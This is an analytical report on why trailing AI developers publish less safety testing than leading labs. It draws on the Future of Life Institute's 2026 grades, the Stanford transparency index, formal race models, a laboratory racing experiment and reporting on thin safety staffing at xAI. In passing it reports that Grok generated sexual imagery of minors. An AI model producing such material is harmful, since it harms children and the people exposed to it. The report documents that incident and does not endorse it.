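# Why trailing AI labs document and test less for safety: explanations other than the race

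## The safety gap between leading and trailing labs

Among companies that build general-purpose AI models, the kind used in chatbots and coding assistants, those with the most capable models publish long accounts of how they tested them for dangerous abilities. Most trailing companies publish less, and some publish nothing on the subject. The usual explanation is that competition leads trailing companies to save time by skipping safety work. Several other explanations also fit this pattern, and they point to different remedies.

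Here, a *leading lab* is a developer whose best model is at or very near the capability frontier, the level of the best existing models. In mid-2026 that meant Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A *trailing lab* also builds general-purpose models but is behind those three in measured capability. The main ones discussed are Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. How far they trail depends on the lab and the measure used. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, when the Future of Life Institute consulted it on 11 April 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A trailing lab can still count as a frontier developer under looser definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a fixed period behind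 the best, for example one year.

The *safety gap* is the difference between leading and trailing labs in published safety documentation and in evidence of safety testing. The most important documents are system cards and safety frameworks. A *system card*, which Google calls a model card, accompanies a particular model and reports its safety tests, safeguards and known limits. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy, applied across models, on which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. Developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of them concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, but they differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they require tests and how much they commit the company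 to do afterwards.

The tests, called *dangerous-capability evaluations*, measure whether a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. It also gave the model 1,507 tasks that required reproducing software vulnerabilities. The leading labs run some of these tests on variants without trained refusals, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI, for instance, has levels called High and Critical. It treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity but below Critical, because the model could not independently produce complete working exploits against hardened real-world targets.

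A lab that releases a model with *open weights* lets anyone download the model's trained parameters, then run and modify the model without the lab's involvement. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have all released major models this way.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts periodically grades AI companies' safety practices. The latest edition, the fourth, is from July 2026 and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey sent to each company. Seven outside specialists in AI research and governance then gave letter grades against absolute standards. Each specialist graded only the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each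 indicator. The institute averaged the specialists' grades into domain scores and the domain scores into an overall score, using the American scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

Three of the domains directly concern testing and documentation. The risk assessment domain covers dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. The safety frameworks domain covers the content of the published policies, and the information sharing domain covers technical disclosure, voluntary reporting and engagement with public policy.

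| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
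| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading labs average about 2.3 overall, and the six trailing labs about 0.75. No company did better than a C+, so the gap is between middling safety practice and very little. The reviewers also criticized the leaders for having almost no independent review of their tests and for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

The gap in grades is widest for risk assessment. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. xAI published test results on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for Grok 4.1, but it assigned the model no risk tier and gave no data on whether the model could automate AI research. For DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the entries for biological and cyber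 risk are "Not Mentioned".

The three leading labs have published safety frameworks, and so have Meta and xAI. The other four companies in the index have not. Some companies outside the index, including NVIDIA and Cohere, have also published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA's and Cohere's emphasise risks in particular domains rather than catastrophic risk alone. A company behind the frontier can therefore still write a framework, but the framework may not constrain it much. The reviewers found that xAI's framework names nobody with authority to act on its thresholds, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

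The order of the companies also depends on the domain. xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but above both on risk assessment and on frameworks. Much of the reversal comes from the current harms domain, which covers performance on safety benchmarks, real incidents and military use. xAI received an F there, with reviewers citing reports that Grok had generated sexual imagery of minors, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, ahead of Meta's D-. Using the overall score to rank companies on testing would therefore misplace xAI. Overall ranks also change between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, ranked xAI fourth.

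### Not testing and not publishing

The grades are based mainly on what companies choose to disclose. A lab that ran no dangerous-capability evaluations looks much the same from outside as a lab that ran them but did not disclose the results, and both can get an F. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its discussion of limits that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice.

Z.ai's entry shows that the distinction is not always clear. Under biological and chemical risk, the grading sheet records that the company released the same version of its GLM-5 model that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. Under cyber risk, the sheet lists GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of finding vulnerabilities in real software and the source of the 1,507 tasks that Anthropic set Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported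 its result as part of a risk assessment, while Z.ai reported its result as a capability score in a technical report, and the institute's staff marked it as unrelated to risk assessment. Z.ai had therefore measured something relevant to danger but published no account of what the result meant for safety.

Trailing labs are also familiar with the idea of such testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a China-based international body, recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Alibaba Cloud employees contributed to the report. It does not represent their employer's views, but their involvement means that ignorance of the practice is unlikely to explain Alibaba's silence.

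Publication has the opposite weakness, since a lab can publish a detailed system card without having tested well. The institute cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that it is true.

Public grades don't show whether a lab tested in private or never ran the tests, and the two cases call for different explanations. A lab that tests in private has already paid for the tests, so it must have another reason for not publishing the results, such as commercial secrecy, fear of liability or the lack of any duty to publish. A lab that never ran the tests may have been in a hurry, short of staff or convinced that there was nothing to find.

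The survey could have helped, because it let companies report practices they had not published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and xAI had not failed to respond before since the index began. All four are trailing labs, so only trailing labs are missing this evidence. Not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators under information sharing. Part of the measured gap therefore reflects companies' willingness to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

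That willingness may depend partly on who is asking. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect that. One, also under information sharing, is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is the company's stance on AI safety regulation. A lab could disclose all of its tests and still lose marks on both.

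The reviewers set the grades, but the institute chose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence they saw. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed. The difference of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is therefore meaningless. The threefold difference between the leading and trailing groups is much harder to attribute to the reviewers' preferences, particularly because they also criticized Anthropic severely. One of them blamed Anthropic's retreat from its own commitments for undermining safety frameworks generally.

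### An independent measure

Ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, would be an imperfect check on these results because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. SaferAI scores companies' frameworks with criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 such criteria.

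*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a more independent comparison led by Stanford, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41 out of 100, and the companies fell into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, with IBM alone at 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, the image company Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

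Mistral and xAI do badly on both indices, but the Stanford results are otherwise quite different. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same group as Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of the three most transparent companies is a leading lab. Most of the disagreement probably comes from what the two indices count. The Stanford index has 34 indicators on how a model is made, including its data, computing power, energy and water, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Of the 30 on the model itself, five concern risks and five concern safeguards. A company can therefore get a respectable score by describing how it built a model without saying much about whether the model is dangerous. The gap seems to be specific to safety, at least for the Chinese labs, which are not more secretive than the leaders about everything.

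The comparison has limits, partly because the Stanford team scored older models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Participation also affected the results, this time to a leading lab's disadvantage. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that hosts the index, lists seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports, and Anthropic is not one of them. Wan and colleagues found that companies that submitted reports scored considerably higher.

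Wan and colleagues argue that because the scores vary so much, transparency mostly reflects how much each company prioritises it, rather than pressures on the whole industry. The variation is evidence against the idea that competition makes every developer disclose equally little. It is weaker evidence against the idea that competition affects some companies more than others, since a company's priorities may themselves be a response to its market position. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers may be able to push companies to disclose more.

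Earlier evidence indicates that the gap is not new and that the leaders' reporting has also been incomplete. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had reported about a previous generation of models. It found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1 and only basic ones for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. Among the leaders, OpenAI had reported tests of its o1 model both before and after adding safeguards, while Anthropic and Google had each reported only one of the two. Google was also late with the model card for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4.

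### Six candidate explanations

Trailing labs may test and document less for safety for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same lab. The race explanation holds that they skip tests and documentation to catch up. A simpler possibility is that they employ too few safety specialists to run the tests and write them up. They may also think their models are too weak to be dangerous, and so not worth testing elaborately. Labs that release open weights may see less point in documenting safeguards that users can remove. Founders and chief executives may believe that the severe risks are remote or exaggerated. The law where a trailing lab is based may also require less testing and disclosure of severe risks than the law where the leading labs are based.

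## What race models predict about a lab that is behind

A race model is a formal model in which developers trade safety against speed because arriving first is worth more than arriving later. These models disagree about how a lab's position affects its behaviour. A lab that is behind might skip safety work to catch up, but in some models the leader cuts safety as well, and older work on patents implies that a lab far enough behind has little reason to race.

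### Weaker teams cut more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers still build on, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions puts a team at a disadvantage.

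The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. We can find this equilibrium by comparing what a team gains and loses from a very small cut in safety, ε.

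The loss matters only if the team would have won anyway. More capable teams still finish ahead in equilibrium, so a team wins when all *n* − 1 rivals have lower capability, which happens with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. In those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster:

loss = ε(*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹

The gain comes from overtaking a slightly more capable rival. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to a rival with almost the same safety level is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. Multiplying that by the increase in the chance of winning gives:

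gain = *es* × ε(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻² / [(1 − *s*′(*x*))μⁿ⁻¹]

Here *s*′(*x*) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The faster it rises, the closer together the teams' scores are, and the more rivals a team can overtake with a small cut in safety.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss. After cancelling, that leaves *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)). A safety level proportional to capability, *s* = *kx*, solves this equation if *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*. The result is:

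*s*(*x*) = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

The formula holds until *s* reaches 1, after which the team takes full precautions.

With five teams and enmity of 1, each team's safety level is its capability divided by 5. A team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so its victory would bring an 80% chance of disaster. A team with capability 4 chooses 0.8. If the maximum capability is 5, the weaker team wins only 0.16% of the time and the stronger one 41%. The weaker team gives up little by cutting safety, because it would rarely have won otherwise, and the cut raises its small chance of winning by a large proportion. It would be more careful with fewer teams or less enmity, choosing 0.5 with only two teams and 0.33 with five teams and enmity of 0.5.

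This model is the closest formal version of the usual explanation for the safety gap, but it doesn't fit trailing labs very well. In the model, a team's safety level depends on its own capability because it can't see how far behind it is. Real labs can tell roughly where they stand from public benchmarks and leaderboards. Also, only the winner's AI can cause harm in the model, so the weakest team's recklessness almost never matters. In reality, a trailing lab's AI can cause harm even if the lab doesn't win the race.

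### When everyone can see the gap

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives payoffs for the same model that show why. If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore gains by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With enmity of 1, that limit is 0.9 for a lead of 0.9 and 0.3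 for a lead of 0.3.

In this version of the model, a leader with a close rival therefore cuts safety too. Because the three leading labs are close together, the model would predict weak safety at those labs as well as at trailing ones. The leading labs' weakened pledges to pause development are at least compatible with that prediction.

Armstrong and colleagues gave only the leader's safety level, because nobody else's affects the outcome, but the same payoffs also imply a level for the second team. To put pressure on the leader, the second team must stay just below the leader's score. Because it is less capable by Δ, its safety level must also be lower by Δ. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the second team's is 0.3. This difference resembles the actual gap between leading and trailing labs.

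However, if the lead grows to 0.4, the safety levels of the leader and the second team rise to 0.8 and 0.4. Both teams become safer, even though the difference in their safety grows. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader can take full precautions and the second team can no longer gain by cutting its own. A widening gap therefore reduces the pressure to cut precautions if teams can see it, but the weakest teams cut the most when the gap is hidden.

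### Followers that race and leaders that wait

Both versions of that model involve a single choice, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances separately, at a fixed rate *g* that is slower than full speed. If the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a rate β.

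Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, the firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause to wait for it. If the two firms are level and safety knowledge has caught up with them, both advance only as fast as that knowledge does.

Whether racing or pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single effective hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between the two values, either can be an equilibrium. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so both patterns are possible. A leader whose rival will race whatever happens still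 does slightly better by racing at once (a payoff of 0.3448) than by first waiting for the rival (0.3396).

The follower races in both patterns without being reckless. The risk depends only on the more capable firm's technology, so the follower adds no danger while it is behind, and catching up increases its profit. A leader that is far ahead of safety knowledge may also refuse to wait, because it would lose too much growth by waiting.

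In this model, followers hurry and leaders are more restrained, but firms choose only their speed, not how much to test. The model can explain why a trailing lab develops quickly and won't promise to pause. To explain why the lab publishes no dangerous-capability evaluations, one has to add the assumption that testing would slow it down.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes a cost of that kind. In its model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, and must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than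 good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

In such a model, a small safety staff could be a result of the race: a lab under pressure hires engineers and buys chips instead of hiring people to run evaluations. The staff would then be a mediator, a factor through which a deeper cause acts. But the model's main results are mostly about how many firms compete and how much each can spend, not which firm is ahead. They predict low safety throughout a crowded industry more directly than a difference between leaders and followers. They also don't imply that a poorer lab is always less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always speed up the arrival of AGI but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

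Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each lab races harder as more labs join, and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all of them. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the commercial prize. The size of the effect is partly an assumption, because Gan set the strength of that contest so that the labs would put half of their computing power into research. Gan also keeps each lab's safety effort fixed, so the model covers how fast labs go but not how much they test.

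### Labs too far behind to race

Economists studying patent races in the 1980s found that a firm that falls behind may do better to spend less or give up. Fudenberg and Koh trace this work to Fudenberg and several co-authors in 1983 and to Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987. In their models, firms can see and respond to each other's progress. Research costs money and only the first inventor receives the patent, so a firm that sees a rival well ahead can expect to pay the costs without winning the reward.

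In AI, this would make the pressure to cut safety strongest for a close second and weak for a lab far behind. If DeepSeek, for example, does not expect to reach the frontier first, the hope of winning is a poor explanation for its F in risk assessment. The lab may still want to save money on testing, but so would any company with a tight budget, whether or not it was in a race.

The models predict different things largely because they assume different costs and rewards. Followers in Fudenberg and Koh's model never give up because development has no direct cost and a firm earns profits without winning. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model don't pay for development either, and in the private-information case they can't see that their position is hopeless. Real labs are somewhere in between, because training large models is very expensive but a lab can sell access to a second-rate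 model or attract investors with it.

The race explanation could still apply to labs that are far behind, for two reasons. Progress in AI may be unpredictable enough for such a lab to jump to the front, which would give it reason to keep trying. These labs may also be racing one another, for instance to offer the most widely used open-weight model. The second reason is plausible, but it makes the race explanation harder to disprove, because almost every lab is close to some rival. Anyone who uses it should name the rival and the prize before looking at the lab's safety record.

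### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between Safe and Unsafe development, at the same time as the rival. Unsafe development was faster and paid more whatever the rival did:

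| Choice | Steps forward | Payoff if rival is Safe | Payoff if rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. At the end, a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

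Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main expectations, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict their play. In a third version, which the researchers added later with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

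The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these null results. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe depended on earlier play. In the fullest version, the coefficient on a player's lead was −0.296 (*p* = 0.048). Each extra step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, and each step behind with correspondingly higher odds. When they left out first-round choices, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113).

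"Falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a summary of these results. The significant estimate, −0.296, applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe, because the analysis allowed the effect of a lead to vary with both players' previous choices. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the coefficients add up to about +0.2, so a lead then went with slightly *more* Unsafe play. The simpler versions, which estimate one average effect of a lead, also give positive coefficients (0.106 and 0.065), but neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

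A rival's last move was a better predictor. A player who had just chosen Safe was more likely to switch to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, with odds about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). This result also depends somewhat on the method. When the researchers used the type of analysis they had originally registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), perhaps because some pairs played less safely throughout.

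The rules also gave players who were behind a particular reason to take risks, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, notes that a company that ends behind is "never subject to this draw at all". A player who expected to lose could therefore choose Unsafe without penalty. A trailing AI lab has no such protection, because courts, regulators and customers can penalise it for a harmful model even if a rival's model is better.

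The experiment shows that some people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, whatever their general attitude to risk. It cannot show that competition causes companies to skip safety tests, because every participant had a competitor and the researchers never varied the competitive pressure. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no customers or safety staff. They also knew the exact probability of a setback, so the null result on risk preferences is weak evidence about companies whose leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is.

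### Predictions an outsider could check

The clearest prediction of the race explanation is that a lab still trying to reach the frontier will do less safety work as it falls further behind and more again as it catches up. Comparing a lab with itself over time is a better test than comparing it with other labs, because its home country and founders usually stay the same. The prediction should fail for labs so far behind that they have stopped trying to catch up. Leading labs should instead cut safety work when their lead narrows. If a lab's testing never changes with its position, competition over position probably isn't the main influence on that testing.

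Safety should also fall as the prize grows or comes closer. The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), on which the later experiment was based, has a small reward in every round and a large prize at the end of the race. When the final prize was close and far outweighed the rewards along the way, unsafe development took over unless a setback was very likely. If unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development, safe strategies spread only when the chance of a setback exceeded about 78%, although everyone would have been better off developing safely once it exceeded 33%. Safe strategies did better when the prize was distant. Outsiders cannot observe the prize directly, but they could check whether a lab tests less when it says transformative AI is near, or before a funding round that depends on its position in the race.

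If a lab is racing, then after a competitor launches a strong model, the lab's next release should come sooner, with a shorter testing period or fewer evaluations than its previous one. This is fairly easy to check for the leading labs, because release dates are public and some system cards report how long outside testers had access. It is much harder to check for labs that publish nothing about their tests, and their behaviour most needs explaining. A quick release after a rival's launch is weak evidence of racing by itself, because companies also time their launches for publicity.

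Finally, race models predict that a lab will first cut the safety work that delays a release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition can increase spending on safety that also improves the product, while companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. It cites as evidence reports of leading firms rushing their dangerous-capability evaluations. A lab in a hurry would therefore keep working on everyday reliability but shorten the evaluations that have to finish before launch. It would also be more likely to publish a system card late than not at all, because writing the card after launch doesn't delay the release.

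The race explains a lack of safety frameworks less easily. Writing a framework takes some staff time but does not delay any particular release, yet four of the six trailing labs have not published one. The reason may be that a framework commits a lab to tests that would delay its later models, so a lab that expects to be in a hurry has reason not to write one. If so, a lab under heavy competitive pressure would be expected to avoid firm promises about testing but remain willing to publish safety research that commits it to nothing.

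## Small safety staffs

A lab may also have no safety framework because it has nobody to write one. Such a lab could take the risks seriously and be in no special hurry, yet still publish little about safety. If a shortage of staff is the main cause, shared tests and outside evaluators could close much of the safety gap, even if competition stayed just as fierce.

### Fixed costs and scarce specialists

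A full set of dangerous-capability evaluations requires roughly the same team at a small lab as at a large one. Biology tests need biologists, and cyber tests need people who can build realistic targets. Someone also has to prepare a version of the model without trained refusals, check that the tests have brought out everything it can do, and write up the results. The amount of work depends mainly on how many kinds of harm the lab tests for and how many models it releases.

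Suppose this work takes 20 full-time people, which is 2% of the staff at a lab with 1,000 employees but 10% at a lab with 200. If the smaller lab also assigned 2% of its staff, it would have four people, who could run some public benchmarks but would struggle to cover biology, cyberattacks and autonomy. The two labs could care equally about safety and still test very different amounts.

The figure of 20 is invented, but the leading labs divide this work among many specialists. Anthropic used eleven experts just to probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with biological and chemical weapons, though they may not have been full-time employees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in a survey for its AI Safety Index, that it had separate subteams or projects for preparedness, dangerous-capability evaluations, alignment evaluations and several kinds of interpretability, the study of what happens inside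 a model. An established lab can also reuse much of its testing equipment for the next model, while a newcomer must build or borrow everything.

Fixed costs matter most for small companies, so they explain little about Meta or Alibaba, whose parent businesses could easily pay for 20 more people. A second mechanism, how safety researchers sort themselves between labs, could affect rich labs too. People who can evaluate severe AI risks are scarce, and many entered the field because they worry about those risks. They are likely to prefer an employer that already has a strong safety team and lets its findings affect releases. A lab with no such team would then find its first good hire the hardest to make, and a small initial difference between labs could grow even if none of them decided to neglect safety.

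The evidence that safety researchers sort themselves among labs is mostly impressions. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies are afraid their staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, finds a much stronger sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other labs. Neither has data on where safety researchers apply or which offers they refuse.

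Zvi also reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest the same week that OpenAI fired three safety researchers. So experienced people are leaving at least one leading lab, and trailing labs could make them offers. Sorting would explain the trailing labs' small teams only if those people turned the offers down.

### What the headcounts show

The smallest reported team is at xAI. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that the company's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as people using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to build cyberweapons. The number comes from two unnamed people and excludes other senior employees who oversaw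 product safety and the model's behaviour. Neither Musk nor xAI responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a broader estimate in March 2026, in a column that also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The labs declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their combined staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373 and the other three labs had 254 between them, but Olson gives no separate figure for xAI.

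Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including security and protecting users' mental health as well as aligning models with human values. It also counted participants in bug bounty programmes, which reward people who report flaws, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. But it probably missed employees whose public profiles didn't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety work is part of all its key teams, so a count of specialists "materially understates" it.

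The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on the number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting ten or more people in its Safety Center, which works on filters, online controls and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size. Meta listed one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security. Alibaba was one of four labs that did not answer. The institute says the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team share safety work, but gives no headcount for either.

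| Lab | Safety staff | Who counts | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | Anyone in safety-related work | Glass.ai's search of public sources, published March 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together | 254 | Anyone in safety-related work | The rest of Glass.ai's total |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | The team for preventing major harms | Two unnamed people, on most of 2025 |
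| Z.ai | 10 or more | Technical staff in product safety | The company's own survey answer, 2026 |

These figures measure different things, so it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic has 40 or 60 times as many safety staff as xAI. Leading labs do seem to have much larger teams, which fits the staffing explanation. The two trailing labs don't fit it, because Z.ai reported more people than xAI had, but xAI has published more about its tests and has a safety framework, which Z.ai lacks.

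If xAI's safety team still had only two or three people when it did this work, a team that small may be enough to produce a basic framework and some test results. A shortage of staff could explain the gaps in xAI's reporting on Grok 4.1, but it is a weaker explanation for a lab that has published no framework at all. At Z.ai, what the safety staff work on may matter more than how many there are.

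### Departures from xAI

xAI's small team also lost its leaders. Siddiqui and colleagues report that three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, followed on 10 February 2026. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) describes him as the head of AI safety, while Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, gives him responsibility for both research and safety. After he left, xAI still had an outside safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

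These departures were part of a wider loss of staff. Ba was the sixth of xAI's twelve founders to leave, and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in March that about a dozen senior engineers had left and that Macrohard, the company's most ambitious project, was paused after its leader quit. Macrohard was meant to do any task an office worker can do. If xAI could not keep enough people for its flagship project, its difficulty in staffing safety may have been mostly a general problem with keeping staff.

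Former employees describe something closer to neglect. Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* relays interviews with The Verge in which one called safety "a dead org at xAI" and another said that Musk regards safety measures as a kind of censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer, who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. Two of these accounts are anonymous and the third is an untested allegation. If Kim is right, xAI fired someone who was trying to do safety work when its safety team had at most a few members.

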